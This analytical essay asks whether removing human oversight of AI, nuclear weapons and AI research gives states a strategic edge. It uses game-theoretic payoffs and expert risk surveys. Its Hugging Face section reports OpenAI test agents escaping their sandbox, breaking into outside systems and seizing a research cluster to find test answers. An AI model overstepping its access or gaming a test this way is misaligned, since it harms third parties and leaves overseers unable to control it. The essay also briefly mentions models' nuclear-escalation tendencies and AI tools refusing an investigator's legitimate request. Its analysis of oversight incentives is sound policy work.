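A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and once officers have checked the warning, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. Software that launched without presidential approval could do so a few minutes sooner. How much those minutes matter depends on how many of its weapons the state would still have if it waited.

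Suppose a state has 500 warheads, 300 of them on submarines that no enemy can find. If it launches on warning, it can use all 500. If it waits, it still has 300 even after a first strike destroys everything on land. No attacker would accept retaliation by 300 warheads, so removing human approval to save a few minutes, and with them the other 200 warheads, adds almost nothing to deterrence. If the enemy could also find the submarines and only ten warheads would survive, the choice would be between using 500 and using ten, and a few minutes could matter a great deal.

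Several nuclear powers have arranged their forces so that they don't have to retaliate quickly. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, which makes sense only if retaliation can wait. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system that could send out launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, later said the automation was meant partly to let leaders wait out a doubtful warning instead of firing at once. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists write of "asymmetric strategic stability", which rests on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. A country that thinks this way needs enough surviving forces to retaliate, and has less use for a fast launch.

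AI could undermine these arrangements. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how better intelligence analysis might reveal the positions of warheads, missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons might knock out command centres very quickly. Even a false belief that the enemy could do this would push a nuclear power towards hair-trigger alert, where it must take ambiguous warnings seriously. Fearon replies, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a defender can randomise the movements of its forces and cut critical systems off from outside networks. If he is right, the minutes saved by removing human approval remain nearly worthless, and even if he is wrong, a state would still gain more by hiding its weapons better than by firing them sooner.

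The minutes that human approval takes also give officers time to catch false alarms, a benefit that a comparison of launch times leaves out. In November 1979, a training exercise ran by mistake on the live computers of the US air defence command, which then showed a Soviet attack under way. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found nothing. A state with nuclear forces that could survive a first strike would gain almost nothing by giving up that check, so nuclear launch is the setting where states lose least by keeping human approval.

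### The battlefield

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a contest between decision cycles. Each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side keeps changing the situation before the slower one has understood it. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, warned that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines. Elsa Kania's 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity* describes the view of Chen Hanghui, of a Chinese army command college, that fighting would one day move too fast for the human mind and people would have to leave most decisions to machines. Other Chinese officers in the report expected people and machines together to outperform either alone.

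Boyd's argument is hard to dispute in close defence against missiles. A sea-skimming missile may come over a ship's horizon 30 kilometres away and, at 700 metres a second, arrive in about 43 seconds. If a sailor takes ten seconds to approve each shot, nearly a quarter of that time has gone before the ship can fire. Drone swarms make the problem worse. If 60 drones arrive within two minutes, one operator taking ten seconds per shot can approve only 12 shots, and approvals that quick would hardly count as practical oversight.

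The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required senior officials to review most of them before development. It exempted weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that come suddenly or in overwhelming numbers, provided that operators supervise them and that they target equipment, not people.

When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone cannot receive approval, so a rule that requires approval at the last moment makes the mission fail. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These are wartime estimates, not results of a controlled trial, but even a much smaller improvement would matter to an army. In many of these drones, a pilot picks the target and the software flies only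 the last stretch, so armies may be able to get most of the gain while a human still chooses what to hit.

The case for speed is weaker when the target is hard to identify. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had worked in a largely automatic mode and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. With so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to occur. Another minute of checking would have done little harm with most of those contacts, although with a real missile it might have led to the loss of the battery.

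Speed can also hurt the state that gains it by making a war harder to contain. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that fast autonomous weapons could make crises less stable. A government that fears losing a war in its first hours has more reason to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that shorter decision times leave less room for hotlines and other means of calming a crisis, and they cite tests from 2024 in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. They also note that training an AI system to be reliable might make such errors less likely. But a state gains little from acting ten minutes sooner than its opponent if its leaders needed that time to call off a mistaken attack.

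Requiring human approval everywhere would put a state at a serious disadvantage in a few kinds of fighting, but removing it would gain the state little in others. The disadvantage also depends on when people give their approval, since limits that they set in advance, as with automated air defences, add no delay when a missile appears.

### AI research

There are more figures for AI research, but most come from the companies that build the models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that public knowledge of automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A government trying to judge a foreign rival's speed has even less information.

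Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human. "Led" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher, but none had reached AL5. Anthropic produced the figures by having its own models rate its own records, including Slack messages.

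The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Anthropic's estimates of the speedup are smaller the more directly they measure research progress. The Decoder reports that the company's code output rose eightfold, which Anthropic said almost certainly overstates the real gain, and that the median estimate in a staff survey was fourfold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

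Staff surveys deserve particular caution. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, judged an earlier Anthropic survey to be weak evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

OpenAI's account of its own laboratory shows a similar gap between activity and progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.) Yet over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI calls the measurements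 preliminary and doubts that the overall pace of progress will match them.

The best outside evidence on review comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI. Output per developer rose 2.09 times, or 1.46 times after the researchers removed trends that affected everyone. They regard these results as an upper bound because the company was so favourable to AI.

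The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI-authored changes took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same authors. Over ten months, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The company kept its pace by letting more changes through without human review, though nobody there decided to abolish human oversight.

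Anthropic has met the same obstacle. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck there. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts dominate. To see how this affects the value of dropping review, suppose a code change takes a person eight hours to write and a colleague two hours to review.

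| Who writes the change | Hours with review | Hours without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| AI, four times as fast | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| AI, eight times as fast | 3 | 1 | 3 times |
| AI, eight times as fast, plus a ten-hour experiment | 13 | 11 | 1.18 times |

Review took a fifth of the time when people wrote the code, and takes two thirds of it when AI writes eight times as fast. Better AI therefore makes it more tempting to drop oversight, even if the reviewers work exactly as before. The main reason to doubt that dropping review would save so much time is that research also involves running experiments. If those take ten hours on scarce chips, as in the last row, removing the reviewer saves only two hours in 13. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

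If two projects each need about three years, with a standard deviation of 12 months in each finishing date, each has a 50 percent chance x of being first. Running 1.18 times as fast would let one project finish five and a half months earlier on average and raise its x to about 63 percent. Running twice as fast would let it finish 18 months earlier on average and raise x to about 86 percent. In the combined model of the previous section, dropping oversight stops being worthwhile at a risk of just under 3 percent in the first case and about 7 percent in the second. The disputed question of whether reviewers or chips are the bottleneck therefore affects how much danger a state will accept.

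The calculation treats the speed-up as constant, but it would change if each model helped to build a better one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop would sustain itself. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls. The growth of this efficiency depends on three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent.

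- s is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements. It is usually well below 1, because ideas become harder to find.
- m is the effect of efficiency on the capability of the models.
- h is the effect of the models' capability on the rate of new improvements.

The total strength of the loops is s + h × m. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even without additional people or chips, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless researchers keep adding them. With the invented values s = 0.3, m = 0.5 and h = 1.2, the total is 0.9, so progress would slow without these additions. Cunningham and colleagues say shortages of human labour are one of the bottlenecks that could limit h. If removing human approval raised h to 1.5, the total would be 1.05 and progress would accelerate without them. A modest change in oversight could therefore have a very large effect when the total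 is near 1.

The feedback loop between AI capability and AI research does not yet appear to be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and calculate that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for that to happen. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and rising. The estimate draws on gains reported by AI engineers, so it has some of the weaknesses of self-reporting. Human approval is also only one possible bottleneck, along with data and computing power for experiments. If one of the others limits the productivity gain, a state could remove every reviewer and still stay below the threshold. A loop that passes the threshold could also fall back below it, because the elasticities that determine its strength can fall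 again.

One piece of evidence suggests that caution slows AI work less than expected. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the workloads it analysed, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the decline by moving other work onto the idle chips. OpenAI measured chip use rather than progress, and work on older models may be less valuable. Still, a laboratory can continue other work while its most dangerous work awaits approval.

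### When oversight makes a system work better

The calculations so far assume that the unsupervised system succeeds as often as the supervised one. If it fails more often, the state that removes oversight may end up slower. Suppose 100 research tasks each occupy an agent for an hour, and supervision adds half an hour to each. With supervision, 60 tasks succeed in 150 hours, 32 of them after a person stepped in. Without supervision, the tasks take 100 hours, so 40 must succeed to match that rate. If more than 20 of the 32 would have failed without help, oversight is faster as well as safer. OpenAI's figures show that people intervene often enough for this to be possible, but not how often it happens, because some interventions may have changed nothing.

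Other evidence supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. A laboratory that removed human judgement about goals would therefore rely on its models for what they do worst. Experienced planners also had to finish the plans that the Nellis software produced. Horowitz has long argued that commanders have little use for weapons they cannot rely on.

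He and colleagues supply evidence against the claim. As human review thinned, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If reviewers had been catching many serious faults, thinner review should have left some sign of it. The researchers rightly treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reversals and quick fixes miss slower harm, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The AI-written changes that were labelled as such may also have been the safer ones.

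If oversight does improve performance, the game is harmony, meaning each state does best by keeping oversight whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty. Most militaries and laboratories are probably in this position for some of their work. But this depends on present systems being unreliable. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the longest-running sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. As models need less help with ordinary tasks, the performance case for human approval of those tasks weakens, and it may disappear for routine code well before it does for the choice of research goals. A government that defends oversight only because it improves results will probably lose that argument for more and more tasks.

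A laboratory also notices only some kinds of failure. When a program crashes, its owner loses time and so has good reason to keep a reviewer who prevents crashes. But a system that does its assigned work well while pursuing some other aim causes its owner no loss in the short run, and measures of speed and quality would not reveal it.

### From faster to decisive

The argument for racing also depends on the first state to reach AGI being able to dominate those that arrive later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for much of their paper that AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control over everyone else, but then question it. Proponents of racing imagine a level of capability at which the leader can overpower a rival one level behind, but dominance may require a very large gap. In the paper's illustration, AI at level 30 might dominate a country whose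 systems are at level 15 but do little against one at level 29.

They give several reasons why a wide gap would be hard to open:

- Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons. Factories and robots improve more slowly than software.
- Returns to additional computing power and data diminish, so catching up is easier than pushing ahead. Followers can also train their systems on the outputs of the leader's.
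- States can steal models. On a five-level scale of security, where the fifth level means holding off the most determined state attackers, AI companies generally reach the second or third.

Rivals might also attack the leading project. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI spreads gradually, like electricity, the advantage may go to the country that uses it best across its economy, which may not be the one that invented it.

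The best reply is that AI could speed up AI research. If AI doubles in capability every year, a three-month lead makes a state's AI about 19 percent more capable than its rival's. If research done by AI shortened the doubling time to a month, the same lead would make it eight times as capable. Theft would also help the rival less, because a model stolen three months ago would be three doublings out of date. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that improvements in algorithms might escape the diminishing returns on chips and data, which could produce a substantial lead. But they argue, as do Katzke and Futerman, that such rapid growth makes AI harder to control, and that a state that loses control of its AI gains no advantage from it.

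Their answer has merit, but it shifts the argument from the size of the lead to the size of the risk, and a government confident of controlling its systems has no reason to accept it. The answer also has a gap, because more capable software gives a state dominance only when it changes what the state can do to its rivals. A state with a model eight times as capable, by whatever measure, would still have to use it to find hidden submarines or get weapons built. It is unclear whether the state could do so before the follower made further progress, and the present evidence has little bearing on this because it concerns code and experiments.

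A state can also be tempted to race by much less than world domination. In RAND's model, a one-year lead in cyber operations or in a few valuable industries would be enough if the government thought the danger small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave such cases aside because the losers could catch up, which would make losing far less frightening. Some of the incentive to race for gain would remain, however.

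Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Because they doubt that racing would bring a decisive advantage, they lower the value of racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but a state still does better by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0) and loses nothing by racing if its rival does not, so any doubt about the rival is enough to make it race. They also argue that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race, and either point would break the tie in favour of restraint. However, a first-mover advantage slightly larger than they allow would make racing alone worth more than mutual restraint and restore the prisoner's dilemma.

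## What a state loses when it loses control of its own AI

A lead over a rival is worth having only if it outweighs the danger a state accepts to get it. Whether a state suffers from losing control of its own AI depends on where the harm falls, though people who regard human oversight as a shared interest usually assume that it will. An escaped system might mainly damage the country that deployed it, mainly damage other countries, or cause a catastrophe for everyone. States face different incentives in each case, even if the damage is equally large.

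### Harm at home, harm abroad and catastrophe for everyone

If a government lets software run its power grid without human approval and its engineers then cannot take back control, its own citizens suffer the blackouts while a rival loses nothing. If an army's drones stop responding to their operators over a foreign province, most of the people killed will be foreigners. An ASI that nobody could constrain would threaten every country, including the one that built it, as would a nuclear war started by a software error.

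The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues covers only shared harm, because both countries bear the cost c if either drops oversight. Its structure also works for local harm. The table uses the earlier numbers, in which arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 4, and a state that drops oversight alone has a 70 percent chance of arriving first. In the first two rows, each state that drops oversight causes an average of 2 points of harm. In the last row, both states lose 2 points whether one or both dropped oversight.

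| Where the harm falls | Both keep oversight (R) | State drops it alone (T) | Both drop it (P) | State keeps it alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the state that dropped oversight | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | Harmony |
| On its rival | 7.0 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| On both | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | Assurance game |

When the harm stays at home, a state loses 0.8 points by dropping oversight whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need a treaty to keep people in charge. When the harm falls abroad, the state gains 1.2 points whatever its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Worse accidents would give each state more reason to want the other to be careful, but no more reason to be careful itself. If the harm abroad were 5 points instead of 2, each state would still gain 1.2 by dropping oversight, and both would end up with 2 instead of 7.

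Most accidents would do damage on both sides of a border. With these numbers, a state loses more than it gains by dropping oversight if it bears more than 60 percent of the harm.

Compensation can shift some of the cost of harm back to the state that caused it, though states seldom pay in full. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and billed the Soviet Union for about 6 million, of which it paid 3 million. Canada made the claim under a 1972 treaty that makes states liable for damage caused by their space objects, and no comparable treaty covers AI.

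### The Hugging Face breach

An escaped AI system starts inside its owner's networks, often with some of its owner's permissions, so it may well do its first damage there. Where it goes next depends on what it is looking for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, in search of answers to the test.

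OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the agents harmed several parties. They caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service and later took control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected, but it had to isolate the model most responsible and delay some of its most advanced training runs. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Hugging Face had to pay for its own defence. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to help analyse the attack because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai to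 go through more than 17,000 of the agents' actions.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

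OpenAI shut the test runs down once it understood what was happening. On a strict definition it had not lost control, since people could still stop the agents. But it had lost practical oversight for some weeks, because nobody who could stop the agents knew what they were doing.

Nobody has made OpenAI pay for the harm to others. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent. He asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for 100 million dollars' worth of computing power for research on defences, rather than suing. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about the risks of its models, as Business Standard's *Senators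 from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

A public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, then sued OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group accuses the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which means leaving other people to bear those harms. The complaint cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations everywhere to strengthen their cyber defences. A recent California law bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But the group is asking for an injunction, so a victory would restrict OpenAI's conduct without compensating Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

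Hugging Face is also an American company, so although much of the harm fell outside OpenAI, nearly all of it fell within the United States. The US government therefore had a stronger selfish reason than OpenAI to insist on better oversight, and it has courts and legislators that can pass some of the cost back to the company. If a Chinese laboratory's agents had done the same thing, the harm would have fallen outside China, and an American court would have had little hold over the people responsible. The self-interested case for oversight is therefore stronger for accidents among a government's own firms than for accidents that cross borders.

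The breach is weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, and a government that trusts its own engineers could decide that it would not make the same mistake. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents. But the known damage was limited and the companies could repair it, so a government might reasonably accept it as part of doing research and carry on.

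### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

No incident so far can show how often a far more capable system would permanently escape human control, so governments have to rely on expert judgement. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Some of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence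 at 10%* (2026). That paper also reports an estimate of about 10 percent from 241 language models, but this adds little because the models learned from text that discusses such estimates.

Grace and colleagues asked other participants about one cause of such a disaster, human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 percent, higher than the median for all causes combined, although a single cause cannot be more likely than all of them together. The two questions went to different people, but the gap still suggests that many participants had no settled figure and that the wording affected their answers.

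AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the median for the general question doubled to 10 percent and the mean rose to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more. Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers predate all the incidents of 2026.

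In the moratorium model, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that builds alone loses on average once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. The 2023 median estimate of 5 percent gives that state an average gain of 0.50, where winning is worth 1. The 2023 mean is above the threshold and gives an average loss of 0.62. The later median is exactly 10 percent, and the later mean gives an average loss of 0.83. A government could therefore conclude from the same survey that it faces a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on which average it uses.

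For this purpose the mean is the better choice if a government has no idea which researcher is right. The payoffs change in proportion to the risk, so averaging the payoffs over all the answers gives the same result as using the average answer. A few very high answers pull the mean up, though, so a government that suspects those researchers of exaggerating will want a figure closer to the median. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the choice between mean and median hardly matters, because all four figures are far above the 1 percent threshold.

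Modellers have not always used the surveys carefully. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from racing. It accepts a median estimate of about 5 percent for human extinction but argues that experts consider broader disasters, such as a permanent loss of control, much more likely. Yet the question that produced the 5 percent figure already included permanent disempowerment. The mean answer in 2023 was close to 15 percent and would have been a better justification.

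People inside the industry often give higher figures, on varying assumptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without naming a period. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of losing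 control irreversibly in the very near term. These are individuals' opinions, not their employers' official risk ratings. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has criticised the habit of quoting such percentages but accepts that the risk is above zero.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can disprove claims that AI could wipe out humanity. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she compares them with religious arguments, and Eric Xing, a computer scientist and microbiologist, explains how hard it would be to make and spread a virus that killed everyone. Even the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who calls a 10 percent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", says nobody knows how to estimate the risk (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could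 Kill Humans*, 2026).

Khlaaf is right that we cannot tell from the Hugging Face breach whether the risk is 5 percent or 20 percent. But a government that refuses to use any estimate still has to decide whether to remove oversight, and if it does so because nobody has proved the danger, it is in effect treating the risk as zero. Xing's objection is more useful to governments because it disputes a particular route to catastrophe. If every route looked as difficult as that one, a low estimate would be reasonable.

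Experts agree more when the bar for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study that asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, if current practices continued. A state could survive a catastrophe of that size, and might be able to shift much of the loss onto other countries. Such estimates are therefore weak evidence about whether states face an assurance game.

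None of these surveys asked how much of the danger human oversight would remove, which is the main factor in the choice about oversight. The table uses the combined model, in which a state that drops oversight alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. For each level of risk without oversight, it shows how low the risk with oversight must be for a state to prefer joint restraint to dropping oversight alone.

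| Risk without oversight | Needed if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good | Needed if it is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (median, 2023 survey) | 0.8 percent or less | 4.6 percent or less |
| 10 percent (median, 2024 survey) | 6.0 percent or less | 9.6 percent or less |
| 18.3 percent (mean, 2024 survey) | 14.7 percent or less | 18.0 percent or less |

The higher the estimate of the risk, the less oversight has to achieve to be worthwhile, provided that it does some good. If the estimate is 5 percent, oversight has to remove almost all of the risk, but at 18.3 percent it has to remove only about a fifth.

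### Who decides and who pays

The models treat each state as one player with one set of payoffs, but people within a state value winning differently. Extinction would kill everyone, so leaders, company founders and ordinary citizens might all score a catastrophe at −9 and still disagree about how much they would gain from victory.

- A head of government who values victory at 1 has a threshold of 10 percent.
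- The founder of the winning company, who values it at 3 because it would bring wealth and fame as well as power, has a threshold of 25 percent.
- A citizen who expects little from it and values it at 0.2 has a threshold of about 2 percent.

At a risk of 5 percent, building alone is worth 0.50 to the head of government and −0.26 to the citizen. If people like this head of government run both states, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, though most of their citizens would be in an assurance game. Racing can then be rational for a government but bad for its citizens. Critics of Katzke and Futerman have made this point against the trust dilemma, objecting that two governments' preferences differ from those of their peoples.

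Smaller disasters divide people more sharply, because some of those who cause them can avoid the consequences. Limited liability means that a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth 1 trillion dollars might be able to earn 200 billion by releasing a system with a 10 percent chance of doing 5 trillion dollars of damage to others. The expected damage is 500 billion dollars, more than twice the gain. But the company can lose only its 1 trillion, so its own expected loss is 100 billion and it releases the system. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, analysed this problem in the 1980s and called it the judgment-proof problem. Liability law is even weaker against the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

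In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but put most of the responsibility on AI developers and on governments and regulators.

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico in September 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45 and 51 percent in each country wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI, while 31 to 40 percent wanted to continue. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that in several of the countries many people would accept falling behind other states if this made AI safer. In another poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Slowing development is closer to keeping oversight than to a moratorium, though few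 respondents can have had approval steps in mind.

Citizens are not always cautious, however. Nearly half of those who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 told Public First that the United States should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks. Someone who fears Chinese domination more than an accident may urge a hesitant president to go faster, although answering a poll commits no one to anything. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of researchers favoured faster progress over the next five years and 34 percent favoured slower.

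Competition between a country's own companies can also weaken oversight. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to Business Standard. If he is right, a company may drop oversight to get ahead of another American company even when its government would prefer restraint, and a rival state would then see that government as racing. But a government can impose the same rules on all its companies at once, which rival states cannot do to each other, and a company that wants to be careful may welcome a rule that also binds its competitors.

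The objection that states are not single players therefore does not justify the view that human oversight is a handicap. It shows that a government can favour racing because the wrong people weighed the risks and gains. Leaders who would gain enormously from victory will accept a much higher risk than the public would, so evidence about the danger might have less effect than supporters of restraint hope.

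### When the loser's AI can also escape

In the moratorium model, a state whose rival is building AI always does better to build too, because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. That changes if the loser's system could also escape control, because a second project then adds danger.

If each project carries its own risk p of escaping control and defeat is worth −1, a state should hold back once p exceeds about 11 percent, even if its rival is building. The state's choice matters only if the rival's system stays under control, because otherwise everyone is ruined whatever the state does.

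Building while a rival holds back stops being worthwhile at 10 percent, as before. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10 percent, an assurance game between 10 and 11 percent, and a harmony game above that. If defeat is worth −3 instead, the assurance game lasts up to 25 percent.

The range of p over which harmony holds depends on whether the winner could contain the loser's escaped system. If the winner has a probability k of failing to contain it, and defeat is again worth −1, harmony holds when p is above 1/(9k).

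| Chance that the winner fails to contain the loser's escaped AI | Risk at which the assurance game begins | Risk at which harmony begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 percent | never |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 56 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 22 percent |
| 100 percent | 10 percent | 11 percent |

Advocates of racing usually believe that the first ASI could defeat anything, which puts them in the top row of the table. People who doubt that AGI would bring a decisive advantage should expect the winner to have more trouble containing other systems, which moves them down the table. They should also expect defeat to be less terrible, which moves them even closer to harmony. But if no AI could overpower a well-defended state, an escaped one might not be able to either, and the catastrophe might be much smaller than −9.

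The case of oversight is more favourable, because a state that keeps people in charge while its rival does not still has a 30 percent chance of winning the race in the combined model. The calculation assumes that supervised AI is safe and that any unsupervised project can cause a catastrophe whether it wins or loses. If the rival's system stays under control, keeping oversight is worth −0.4 on average, while dropping it is worth −9p. Keeping oversight alone is better once p exceeds about 4.4 percent, just above the roughly 4.3 percent at which the assurance game begins and mutual oversight becomes worth keeping.

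*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Its model assumes that an uncontrolled ASI would harm both its developer and the rival state, and identifies the level of harm above which a state would pause even if the other kept racing. When the harm exceeds both states' thresholds, the paper calls the result "Safe Harmony". It concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, since states must first perceive the harm as severe enough.

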